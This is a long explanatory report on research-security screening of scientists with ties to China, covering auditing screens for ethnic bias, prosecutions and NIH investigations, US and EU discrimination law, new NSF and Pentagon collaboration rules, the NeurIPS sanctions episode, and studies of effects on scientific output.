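Leaving out a person's name does not always hide their identity. In their key findings, Stoff and colleagues refer only to "a senior faculty member at the University of Tennessee", but they also mention the Chinese laboratory and the field, so anyone with a publication database could identify the person in minutes. The study opens with a disclaimer that naming people or institutions does not imply that they broke any law, and it recommends looking into damage and grant compliance, not opening criminal investigations.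 These are good precautions, but a newspaper that repeats the numbers may leave them out, so a careful writer puts the limit in the same sentence as the accusation.

When the office corrects a finding, it should send the correction to everyone who received the original, such as a funder or another university. It should also tell the publisher of any list or database that contained the mistake, or the next screener will find it there again.

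### The finding on the joint paper

The university from the opening example still has to decide about the machine-vision paper. Suppose the office has followed every step and has written this (invented) finding:

> The laboratory does defence research. Its website, which we saved on 3 December 2026, gives a Chinese title that includes "national defence science and technology". Nine of the 64 papers we found from the laboratory since 2021 are about detecting ships or vehicles. The laboratory is not on the Section 1286 list of July 2026 or on the Entity List. We searched the PLA's public award notices for 2023 to 2026 and found no contract in the laboratory's name. We could not search classified contracts. We found no evidence that any military uses the laboratory's methods. The proposed co-author has worked at the laboratory since 2022. A 2019 paper from an air force university has an author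 with the same name in pinyin, but we have not found the name in characters, so we draw no conclusion from the match. We sent this text to the laboratory on 4 December. It replied that its designation is current and that the proposed project is civilian.

This supports the second claim for the laboratory. It would be wrong to shorten that claim to "the co-author works for the Chinese military", because the folder shows only where that person works. The two watchlists showed no link but the laboratory's own website did, so an office that checked only the lists would have missed it. The laboratory's reply is useful because it confirms the designation, but the office cannot check whether the word "civilian" is accurate.

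The finding informs the university's decision but does not settle it. If the paper is about finding vehicles in aerial images, the laboratory's designation and its nine papers on similar subjects are good reasons to decline. If it is about reading road signs, the university might agree on condition that the partners publish everything and exchange no controlled equipment or unpublished data. In either case, the university should base its decision on the subject of the research and what the two groups would exchange, not on the co-author's nationality.

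The university's own scientist should also see the finding, because the published paper, with both names on it, will be the evidence for the third claim. If the Pentagon adds the laboratory to the Section 1286 list next year, Pentagon staff will count the co-author as a tie to a listed organisation in any grant application the scientist makes within five years, even though the laboratory was not listed when the two groups wrote the paper.

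## How screening becomes ethnic profiling, and how to test for it

The research office decided on the joint paper without asking where the co-author was born. Many agencies say their screens don't ask about birthplace either, and most of them are probably right. But a screen can flag mostly researchers of Chinese origin without any record of their origin, because other records correlate with ancestry. It is hard for an outsider to find out whether an agency intended this, but easier to count how often the screen is wrong about each group.

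### How ordinary records stand in for ancestry

The crudest way to screen researchers is to search by surname. An analyst with a week to check 5,000 grant holders might start with everyone called Zhang, Wang or Li, reasoning that China's recruiters start there too. Even if every later step is careful, the results will be skewed, because nobody has checked a Miller who takes the same money. Software adds to the problem when it merges the records of different people whose names are spelled the same in Roman letters.

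An office can also treat nationality or birthplace as a risk factor. From 2008 the Netherlands barred Iranian nationals from certain courses involving nuclear technology, to comply with UN sanctions. For a time the University of Twente refused all students from Iran, arguing that it could not keep them out of open lectures, according to DutchNews.nl's *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012). Such a rule is at least visible, so three people with both Dutch and Iranian nationality, one of them a professor, could challenge it in court.

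Co-authorship is a less obvious proxy for national origin. Scientists who grew up in China often trained there and kept in touch with former classmates, so they tend to write more papers with colleagues in China. A screen that counts such papers will give them higher scores on average. The count may reasonably measure contact with Chinese institutions, but it also predicts fairly well who was born in China.

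### DARPA's question about family and friends

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran into this problem in September 2021, when it began rating the senior researchers on each proposal from "low" to "very high" risk, based mostly on their foreign affiliations and funding over the previous four years. *DARPA screens for "risk" in researchers' foreign affiliations* (Ambrose, 2022) reports that the first version of the rubric also let reviewers consider ties to family and friends abroad.

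DARPA did not collect nationality or citizenship or count either as a factor, according to Caltech's *Update on DARPA implementation of Foreign Influence Program* (2021). But anyone who emigrated from China as an adult almost certainly has relatives or friends there. Asking about them therefore reveals most of the information the agency chose not to collect, and the researcher can do nothing to improve the answer.

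DARPA removed the wording in December 2021, saying it had not reflected the policy's intent. APA Justice, which campaigns for Asian American scientists, credits the change to Ed Lazowska, a University of Washington computer scientist who had to work through many layers of officials to get it. The group doubted that anyone could repeat this each time an agency made a similar mistake. Scott Myers, who leads the programme, told Defense One (2025) that academics had called it McCarthyism and that scientists in DARPA's own building had protested. A department-wide review process replaced the rubric in October 2023, according to DARPA (2025).

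The rest of the rubric was easier to defend. It covered affiliations with institutions under US export restrictions and money from foreign governments, which researchers choose. After a "high" rating, the applicant could still propose changes, and DARPA's deputy director could still approve the work. But the rubric did not list which countries were "strategic competitors", so applicants had to guess which ties would count.

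### An example in which nobody looks at ancestry

A screen can go badly wrong even if it includes no question about relatives. In an invented example, a funding agency checks 2,000 researchers for people who have taken money from a foreign defence laboratory and hidden it. Half of the researchers have many co-authors in China and half have few. Each group contains five people who hid such money, and the screen, which scores researchers on their Chinese co-authors and affiliations, flags all ten.

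| | Many Chinese co-authors | Few Chinese co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real cases | 5 | 5 |
| People flagged | 80 | 10 |
| Innocent people flagged | 75 of 995 (7.5%) | 5 of 995 (0.5%) |
| Precision | 6% | 50% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |

An innocent person in the first group is 15 times as likely to be flagged as one in the second, although no one looked at ancestry. An agency that judged the screen only by the offenders it caught would see no problem with it, because it missed none.

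The two groups differ in their co-authors, but an auditor wants to compare false flags by ancestry. Suppose that 800 people in the first group and 50 in the second have Chinese ancestry, and that the false flags fall evenly within each group. About 60 of the 850 researchers with Chinese ancestry then get a false flag (7 per cent), against about 20 of the other 1,150 (under 2 per cent). The ratio is about four, smaller than the ratio between the two groups, because co-authorship is an imperfect proxy for ancestry. Researchers without Chinese ancestry who collaborate a lot with China also face the higher rate of false flags.

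### How to audit a screen

An audit puts the same figures together for a real screen.

1. Sort everyone screened by ancestry, using what people have reported about themselves or, failing that, their names.
2. In each group, divide the innocent people flagged by all the innocent people. This is the group's false-positive rate.
3. Work out the precision of the flags in each group.
4. Run the screen again with narrower criteria, and compare both figures with the first run.

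For the fourth step, suppose the agency stops scoring co-authors at Chinese universities in general and flags only researchers who have published with a designated defence laboratory or received money from one. The new screen flags 14 people in the first group and seven in the second, and finds four of the five real cases in each. The number of innocent people flagged drops from 80 to 13, but two of the ten real cases are missed. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a flag leads to, but the agency can now weigh the extra cases its broader criterion found against the extra innocent people it flagged.

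The first group still has ten false flags and the second has three. If the two groups faced the same risk, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 11. A single university could not conclude much from that, so several would have to pool their results.

Real cases may also be more common in one group. Suppose the first group had 40 real cases instead of five, and the original screen found all of them among its 80 flags. Precision would be 50 per cent in both groups, and the agency could fairly say that its flags were equally reliable for everyone. But the screen would also flag 40 of the 960 innocent people in the first group, or 4.2 per cent, which is still eight times the rate in the second. When real cases are more common in one group, an imperfect screen generally cannot equalise both precision and the rate of false flags, so an audit has to report both.

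A simpler test is to run the same file through the software twice, once under a Chinese name and once under an English one. This would catch a surname filter, but it would find nothing wrong in the example above, because that screen never used names.

Auditors who infer ancestry from names guess as crudely as the analyst with the surname list. They will misclassify a Virginian of English descent named Lee, and some people who took a spouse's name. These errors may be tolerable when comparing large groups, and auditors do not use the guesses to make decisions about individuals.

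### The China Initiative

The China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022, is the best-documented example of what went wrong in practice. Attorney General Jeff Sessions presented it as a way to fight economic espionage and the theft of intellectual property. Defense News counts 77 cases, about 30 per cent of which concerned academics accused of hiding Chinese partners or funding. In many of those, the rules had not required disclosure or the alleged partners or funding did not exist. Prosecutors later dropped most of the charges against academics.

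The 77 cases involved 148 individual defendants, according to *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024). Reporters at MIT Technology Review classed nearly 90 per cent of the defendants as people of Chinese heritage in a database published in December 2021.

That share does not prove profiling by itself, because a programme aimed at one government will mostly find people with ties to its country. The Economic Espionage Act, a 1996 law against stealing trade secrets, is a better comparison because it applies whoever the thief works for. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study in the Cardozo Law Review, used defendants' names to identify those of Chinese descent. They were 17 per cent of those charged from 1997 to 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards. Either more theft by China or closer scrutiny of Chinese suspects could explain the rise.

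SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, describes later research that extended the name-coding to 384 individual defendants charged between 1996 and 2021. A 2021 study by the legal scholar Andrew Kim found that the Justice Department issued press releases about 83 per cent of defendants with Chinese heritage but only 51 per cent of those with Western names, MIT Technology Review reported. A list of known cases built from press releases will therefore over-represent defendants with Chinese heritage. If there were 100 defendants in each group, the list would include 83 and 51 of them, so 62 per cent of it would be Chinese instead of 50 per cent. Only 3 per cent of the cases in Kim's study involved university workers, so universities are an odd place to concentrate the search.

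### How investigators misread the evidence

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement. According to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ drops China Initiative case against MIT professor*, they claimed that Chen and his research group had received at least $29 million from abroad, including $19 million from China's Southern University of Science and Technology. MIT's president answered that the agreement with the Chinese university was departmental and had MIT's support. The prosecutors had treated a contract between two universities as one professor's foreign funding.

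Prosecutors dropped the case a year later. Rachael Rollins, by then the US attorney in Massachusetts, said new information concerned the "materiality" of the alleged omissions, meaning whether they could have affected the funding agency's decision, which is a requirement for fraud. Andrew Lelling, the prosecutor who had charged Chen, had already written in November 2021 that the initiative had "lost its focus", according to WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*.

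The U.S. Department of Justice still has its announcement of Chen's indictment online, with a note at the bottom about the dismissal. A screener who saved the page in early 2021 has a copy of the accusation without that note.

The case against Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, centered on a real affiliation, a second post at Beijing University of Technology. Prosecutors alleged that Hu had hidden it while doing research for NASA. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from paying for work that involves collaborating "bilaterally in any way with China or a Chinese-owned company" (quoted in Choate's *Professor Accused of Hiding China Ties from NASA Acquitted of All Charges*).

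Hu, a Tennessee professor, had a second job in Beijing, but the university's letter to NASA, sent with the grant applications, said that the restriction did not apply to its faculty, according to Republic World (2021). CSET notes that Hu was the first of the charged professors of Chinese origin to go to trial. The trial ended in June 2021 with a hung jury, and in September the judge acquitted Hu, finding no proof that NASA had lost anything of monetary value. Arnold & Porter (2021), a law firm, adds that NASA had said it would have reviewed the application more closely had it known of the Beijing post. The omission might therefore have mattered to NASA, but that falls far short of showing a scheme to defraud it.

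Beijing University of Technology has since won AI contracts from the Chinese military, so a screener today could make a new mistake by treating the same affiliation as evidence against Hu. The contracts came years after Hu's indictment and are not evidence about him.

Misreadings of this kind predate the initiative. In 2015 the government accused Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, of sharing information about a sensitive device called a pocket heater. As Gorski and Toomey (2021), two civil liberties lawyers, recount, Xi's emails discussed a different device, and prosecutors withdrew the charges after physicists explained the difference. By then the FBI had already arrested him. The mistake resembles errors in reading papers and patents, where a keyword matches but the content does not.

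### The NIH investigations

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, ran a larger campaign that mostly ended in administrative penalties. Their staff compared grant documents with published papers to find affiliations and funders that scientists had not declared. By June 2020 they had listed 399 scientists "of possible concern", and the FBI had supplied 121 of the names, according to Science's *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe*. Investigations had come out "positive" for 63 per cent of the 399 and "negative" for 19 per cent, with the rest pending. The Intercept (2021) reported that about 93 per cent of the investigations concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions.

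*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures. By June 2026 NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists and had contacted the universities of 273 of them. The table divides those 273 by the source of the original concern.

| Who raised the concern | Cases | Asian | White | Serious violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff | 135 | 78% | 19% | 81% |
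| The scientist's own institution | 85 | 64% | 29% | 88% |
| The FBI | 53 | 81% | 6% | 96% |

A serious violation means an undisclosed grant, talent-programme award, company stake, patent or other financial conflict of interest. Of the 273 scientists, 122 resigned or lost their jobs. Reviewers found no violation in ten cases. The violations are breaches of disclosure rules, not evidence that any army received the research.

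White scientists make up a larger share of the institutions' own reports than of the FBI's referrals, which might suggest that where investigators start affects whom they find. The evidence is weak, since a single cancer centre supplied a fifth of the institutional reports.

### The defence of the screens

Officials can reasonably answer the charge of profiling by pointing out that their screens examine institutions and undisclosed money, which are things people choose, and that some of the concealment was real. Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist whom a jury convicted of lying about a Chinese recruitment programme, is not of Chinese origin. The NIH counts two further convictions, those of Xiao-Jiang Li of Emory University and Song-Guo Zheng of Ohio State. The agency also recovered or reached agreement on nearly $40 million in repayments, most of it without criminal or civil action by the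 Justice Department.

The defenders can also explain the lopsided numbers. If Chinese programmes mainly recruit scientists of Chinese origin, an even-handed search will find more violations among them. GAO's *Research Security* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, tested part of this explanation on 657 NIH allegations. Cases in which China was the country of concern involved Asian researchers more often than other cases did, but among those accused, the proportion with a serious violation did not differ significantly by race. GAO concluded that the data did not indicate discrimination in the outcomes.

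The invented agency in the worked example also looked only at institutions and money, and it also caught real offenders in both groups. It still flagged 75 innocent people in one group and five in the other. So the first part of the defence answers an accusation of bad intent but does not address the error rates. Lieber's conviction shows that the search could reach a white professor, but not how often it wrongly reached Chinese ones.

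The NIH figures are a stronger answer. In the example, 6 per cent of the flags in the first group were right, whereas 86 per cent of the NIH's contacts with institutions turned up a serious violation. At that stage the agency was plainly not accusing scientists at random. Critics who say the whole campaign targeted innocent people have to explain those numbers.

Equal results among the accused do not show whether the earlier steps treated racial groups equally. GAO found that the number of investigations differed significantly by race, even after adjusting for citizenship and the year of the allegation. The data also cover only people whom somebody had already named, so they cannot show whether the search that produced those names was biased.

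Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom have failed to declare something. Investigators pick 500 people at random from the first group and 50 from the second. They find 50 violations in the first group and five in the second, a success rate of 10 per cent in both. But they have caught half of the rule-breakers in the first group and one in 20 in the second. To detect this disparity, an auditor would have to check a random sample of scientists whom nobody had accused, and no agency appears to have done so.

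A difference in recruitment would justify flagging more people in one group. But it would not show that innocent members of that group must face a higher risk of being flagged, because a narrower criterion might catch nearly as many offenders. The fourth step of the audit is therefore the most important one for an agency that wants to defend its screen.

### Discrimination law in the United States

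Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, so it covers nearly every American research university. In 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that the statute itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. Federal regulations had gone further and barred methods with a discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact.

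The government is now removing that second protection. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules that December (*Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations*, 2025), and the Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to the Federal Register.

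This difference determines the likely outcome of the two cases above. A surname filter sorts people by ancestry on purpose and remains very hard to defend. The hypothetical agency with its 75 false flags would probably be safe under Title VI, even if it had seen the audit and changed nothing. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that intent means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A university that uses a screen to hire staff faces more legal risk, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the separate law on employment.

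The Justice Department argues that liability for unintended effects pushes institutions to study outcomes by race and then use race to even them out. That objection would be fair if the audit described here set a different threshold for each group, but it produces a better criterion that applies to everyone.

Research agencies have a separate duty under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to carry out research security in a way that does not "target, stigmatize, or discriminate" by race, ethnicity or national origin. The act ties this duty to Title VI, so it may also be limited to intentional discrimination, although the word "stigmatize" could make it broader.

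### Discrimination and automated decisions in Europe

EU law does cover unintended effects. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In the example, a narrower screen found eight of the ten offenders and falsely flagged 13 people, compared with 80 for the broad screen. An agency that kept the broad screen would struggle to justify it as necessary, unless the two offenders the narrower one missed were very dangerous.

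The Council of the European Union's non-binding *Council Recommendation on enhancing research security* (2024) recommends that member states avoid both direct and indirect discrimination and adopt "country-agnostic" policies, which look for risks wherever they come from. But one of its four categories for judging a project is the profile of the partner's country, including whether that country has an aggressive civil-military fusion strategy. These provisions are consistent only if reviewers treat the country's profile as a reason to question the partner institution, not a scientist in Europe who was born there.

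The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it seriously affects them. The EU's highest court extended this in 2023 to a credit score on which a lender relied heavily. By the same logic, a decision would probably still count as automated if a clerk approved every flag without reading the file. The GDPR does not cover member states' national security activities. The United States has no general federal counterpart, so an American scientist whom software flags for a grant agency depends mostly on that agency's procedures.

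The Netherlands shows how much work it takes to stop using nationality as a shortcut in screening. In 2012 its Supreme Court struck down the ban on Iranian students, which conflicted with the European Convention on Human Rights (Univers, 2012). The Dutch state had claimed it could not comply with the sanctions without singling out Iranians, but the court was not convinced because other countries had done so.

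The Dutch government nevertheless planned a new law to screen researchers and master's students from outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. After legal advice, the education minister withdrew that plan in a January 2025 letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2025). The new version would screen everyone with access to sensitive technology, including Dutch citizens. The minister noted that this would also benefit security, because nobody could avoid the check by entering through another EU country.

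The broader version then proved unworkable. A second letter, the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), reports that it could lead to far more checks than necessary. The government also has too few people who understand both the technology and the security risk well enough to decide which projects are sensitive. It is studying a narrower law. Its coalition agreement had again proposed screening only people from outside the EU, and the minister had to repeat that this would not stand up in court. Proposals keep returning to nationality because it is easier to check than whether a project is sensitive.

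### Safeguards and demands

The Asian American Scholar Forum, an organisation of researchers, objects to vague criteria as well as to bias. In 2025 it opposed the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal research funding to people with certain foreign ties. The bill did not clearly define "affiliation", which the forum warned could lead to arbitrary and biased enforcement. The word could mean a salary, an honorary title or a second address on one paper. More than 750 scholars signed a letter against the proposal, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill, according to the forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025). The forum asks for transparency, due process and fairness, while APA Justice has made more specific requests, including a single website for all the agencies' disclosure rules and a regular way for researchers to report problems.

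GAO looked for five safeguards at the five agencies that provide most federal research money: the Pentagon, the Energy Department, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

| Safeguard | What the agencies do |
|---|---|
| Written, public procedures | Only the NIH have documented all of theirs |
| Demographic data on the people under review | Only the NIH have usable data |
| Several levels of review | All five |
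| Staff training on discrimination | The NSF requires it; the Pentagon and the Energy Department are developing it |
| Public commitment by leaders | The Energy Department, the NIH and the NSF |

A second review, the most common safeguard, would not have helped in the worked example, because a second reviewer who shares the first one's suspicion of Chinese co-authors will approve the same flags. Public commitments are welcome and easy to make, but written procedures are more useful because a scientist can check whether an agency followed them.

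No agency has tested whether its safeguards work. The Energy Department rejected GAO's advice to do so, saying it had designed its process to prevent discrimination and its civil rights staff had reviewed it. The Pentagon did not comment. Officials at the four agencies without usable data cited a lack of staff, legal limits and the worry that scientists would distrust any agency that asked about their ethnicity. That last worry is reasonable, but an outside body could hold the data and return only totals, so that nobody who decides on grants sees an individual's answer.

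Appeals are also weak. Agencies normally deal with the university, because it holds the grant, and some of the people GAO interviewed said that universities may put their relationship with the funder ahead of defending an employee. NIH officials said that scientists could appeal to the agency themselves but that none had. One interviewee said that accused scientists often do not receive enough information to dispute the claims against them.

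The CHIPS and Science Act requires the NSF to survey the demographics of science faculty at federally funded universities, with the first survey due by August 2027. The survey will cover race, ethnicity and citizenship but not national origin, so an auditor could use it to compare Asian researchers with others but could not tell which Asian researchers were born in China.

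## Effects on scientific collaboration

In 2025 and 2026 the US Congress and two American funding agencies went beyond decisions about individual laboratories and tried rules under which a name on a government list is enough to stop a project. Papers take years to appear, so publication data cannot yet show the effects of the newest rules. But several teams have measured what happened to scientists after the investigations that began in 2018.

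### The SAFE Research Act

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal grants to researchers with loosely defined foreign "affiliations". Publishers objected that the bill treated a joint publication as presumptive evidence of collaboration. They had a point, since two people can be named on the same paper without having worked together much. The penalty would also have extended to unrelated research, so someone with such a paper on metal alloys might have lost a grant for work on medical imaging.

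According to *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (McKenzie, 2025), Congress dropped the act from the final defence bill that December. It also dropped a Senate proposal to stop universities with Pentagon research money from signing contracts with certain foreign bodies, and a House proposal to bar the lead scientists on defence projects from working with such bodies for three years. It kept a milder rule that discourages the Pentagon from funding basic research done with certain Russian and Chinese institutions but allows case-by-case waivers.

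A later, similar bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4525, would forbid anyone to spend federal research money on collaboration with an organisation on a government restricted list, or with an individual "associated" with one. Unlike the SAFE Research Act, it restricts how people spend a grant rather than who can hold one, so an old joint paper would matter less. But "associated" is about as vague as "affiliation", and the White House science office would have to write guidance on it.

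### The National Science Foundation's ban

Without waiting for a new law, the NSF announced a ban on 8 July 2026 in a letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. Researchers may not use NSF money for research in collaboration with any organisation on the lists in the letter's appendix, or with its employees. The senior people on a grant may not hold a post at such an organisation or take research money from it. They and their university must certify this when they apply.

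University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities* tells staff that unpaid, part-time and voluntary posts count under these terms, so even an unused honorary title could lead NSF to reject a professor's application. The ban also covers employees of listed institutions. If a professor's former student takes a job at Shanghai Jiao Tong, which is on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list, the professor could not use NSF money to finish their work together.

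The US National Science Foundation (NSF) plans to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions, which it used to assess case by case (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the change "commendable and commonsense". The NSF was the largest source of the money that Stoff and colleagues traced to papers with Chinese defence laboratories.

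The NSF built its ban from lists that others had drawn up for other purposes. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) warns its staff that the lists rest on different laws and carry different restrictions. Hu (2026), in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, objects to the ban on these grounds. One of the lists is the Pentagon's register of Chinese military companies, which includes Baidu and BYD. According to Hu, that register only keeps companies out of the American military's supply chain, and a telecommunications list only keeps products off the American market. The newspaper obviously wants the ban withdrawn, but Hu's description of the lists is consistent with UCSF's. Under the ban, an AI researcher could not spend an NSF grant on work with a Baidu employee, although the Pentagon did not forbid such research when it listed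 Baidu.

The ban also misses some of the laboratories that worry people most. The defence laboratory in the invented finding on the machine-vision paper was on neither the Section 1286 list nor the Entity List. An NSF grant could not pay for work with a linguist at Shanghai Jiao Tong, but it could pay for work with that laboratory unless one of the other lists names it.

The letter does not define "research collaboration", so nobody outside the agency knows exactly what the ban forbids. The law firm Steptoe advises universities to check joint papers, visiting scholars, shared data and even purchases of standard research tools from listed companies (*New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks*). Guancha's *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's reporting, also raises the question of whether a public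 conversation at a conference would count. In the same account, Kevin Wozniak of the university association COGR points out that co-authors have not necessarily collaborated. The NIH nevertheless treats co-authorship as one factor in deciding whether a grant holder has broken its rules.

Such vagueness creates legal risk when a university must sign a certification. A university that knowingly or recklessly certifies something false can face penalties under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. A compliance officer who can't tell which Wei Zhang works for a listed institute will probably refuse the project. Such refusals raise recall and lower precision, and they happen in hundreds of offices that nobody audits.

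*Science* described the ban as covering "nearly all Chinese research institutions", in an opening reproduced in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. This slightly overstates its reach, since Tsinghua as a whole is not on the lists. Tsinghua recently hired Omar Yaghi, a winner of the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, from Berkeley. A wider proposal from the White House budget office would cover every "foreign entity of concern", and *Science* reported that it would also stop federally funded Americans from working with Yaghi.

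The NSF planned to put the final wording into its new grant guide and to begin the ban in the fiscal year that started on 1 October 2026. By early December it had dropped some of its most controversial proposals on grants. McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, reports that research groups were still pressing the agency to narrow the limits on international work.

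### The Pentagon's order to 30 universities

On 17 August 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 American universities to review their ties with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with organisations linked to "rebranded" Confucius Institutes, the Chinese cultural centres that most American campuses have closed. The universities had two weeks to complete the review, check whether sensitive research was exposed and end "problematic" partnerships. Otherwise they would lose eligibility for future federal research funding.

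The department did not publish the names, but an official gave them to the trade news site DefenseScoop, which listed them in *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries*. The list includes Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, as well as Drake, Bryant and Northeastern State University in Oklahoma, which few people would associate with weapons research. Nobody explained why these 30 were chosen, though the Confucius Institute clause may be why some of the smaller universities were included. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, which came first in Stoff and colleagues' count of papers with defence laboratories, is not on the list.

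Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the order implied wrongdoing without evidence. Spreitzer told the Associated Press that the council had helped to develop the first version of the list and that most of its members had since moved away from the institutions on it (Hollingsworth (2026), in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*). Spreitzer also feared that universities would have to answer for partnerships older than the list. This worry is reasonable, since Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong had been added only a few weeks earlier.

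On 19 October the department announced that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" their ties to listed institutions, with more than 80 "termination-related actions" between them, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). The count is hard to interpret because an action could mean closing a busy joint laboratory or letting an unused student exchange lapse. The headline of The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) refers to 80 agreements, but its first paragraph refers to 80 relationships that universities "have" ended or "will" end. The total is fewer than three per university, and the announcement does not give the number of ties that the universities reviewed, so it does not show what share they cut.

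The universities went further than the list required. As a precaution, some ended ties with organisations that the list does not name. The department praised seven universities for acting quickly and not "settling for minimum compliance". That praise gives compliance officers at universities that depend on the department's money another reason to cut ties in doubtful cases.

### The NeurIPS handbook

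A conference can overshoot in the same way without a government order. On 23 March, NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, published the handbook for its December 2026 meeting. The NeurIPS Foundation, which runs the conference, is subject to American law, including sanctions, so the handbook barred submissions from sanctioned institutions. To show which ones, it linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions.

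The tool searches narrower lists as well as the sanctions that NeurIPS has to follow. These lists include Chinese technology companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. Americans may not trade these companies' shares but may otherwise do business with them. Anyone who followed the link could conclude that scientists at those companies were now barred from publishing at the conference or reviewing or editing its papers.

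The reaction built over three days. Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott, and other researchers joined them. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to any institution on the list, announced on 26 March that she would not review for the conference that year. Others wanted the foundation to move out of the United States. On 27 March the organisers apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. They replaced the link with one to the page that lists sanctioned people and companies, and rewrote the policy, saying it was consistent with previous years.

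The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, which mistakes NeurIPS for a neuroscience meeting, reports that Tan welcomed the correction but still objected to American control over academic publishing. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, asked whether the organisers had ever requested an exemption from the Treasury. Such requests can work. In 2004 the Treasury's sanctions office reversed a ruling that would have required journals to seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, including Iran and Cuba.

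Screeners make the same error when they treat a match on any list as evidence of military work. In this case, thousands of authors could check the list themselves, and the error lasted four days. A scientist whose grant application fails because of a similar mistake may never learn which list the reviewer used.

### What happened after 2018

Scientists' output changes for many reasons, so most studies of the effect of scrutiny compare two groups before and after the investigations. Suppose scientists with co-authors in China went from ten papers a year to nine, while scientists with co-authors in other countries went from ten to 9.5. The first group's output fell by one paper a year, but half a paper of that probably had nothing to do with China. The estimated effect is the other half a paper, or 5 per cent of the group's earlier output. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design,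 and it works only if the two groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the investigations.

Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues studied the effects of the NIH investigations in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (PNAS, 2024). They tracked the publications of more than 113,000 scientists in the United States from 2010 to 2021, and compared those who had worked with partners in China with those whose foreign partners were elsewhere. Output fell among scientists with Chinese partners relative to the others, and the fall was larger when the study accounted for each paper's impact. It was also larger in fields that had relied more on NIH money and on work with China, as one would expect if the investigations were the cause. Most of the scientists had never been investigated, so the result mainly reflects how the investigations affected scientists who were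 not targets.

For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), also in PNAS, Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 per cent of those who had held federal grants now intended to avoid applying for them. The survey had no comparison group, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond. It also ran at a bad time, around when the Justice Department closed the China Initiative. Thinking about leaving the country is far from doing it, but scientists can stop applying for federal grants immediately.

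The same team used the affiliations on more than 200 million papers to trace scientists' moves, and found a steady rise in the number of scientists of Chinese origin returning to China from the United States. The rise began before 2018, and better salaries and laboratories in China must explain part of it.

The effects on China are less clear. In *Does Chinese research hinge on US coauthors?* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Céline Antonin and colleagues used Scopus to compare Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans. After the China Initiative began, the average quality of papers and co-authors fell for the first group relative to the second. The decline was largest for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. Many moved away from American co-authors and towards more basic research.

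*Building a Wall Around Science*, by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues (2024), uses CVs and publications to examine the United States and China. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16 per cent less likely to take a doctorate in the United States, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. More of these students went to other English-speaking countries. Scientists in China cited American work much less, but their average productivity did not fall. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2 to 6 per cent less productive.

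Studies like this usually infer ethnicity from names, which puts a few people in the wrong group. This makes the groups look more alike, so the true effects are probably a little larger than the measured ones.

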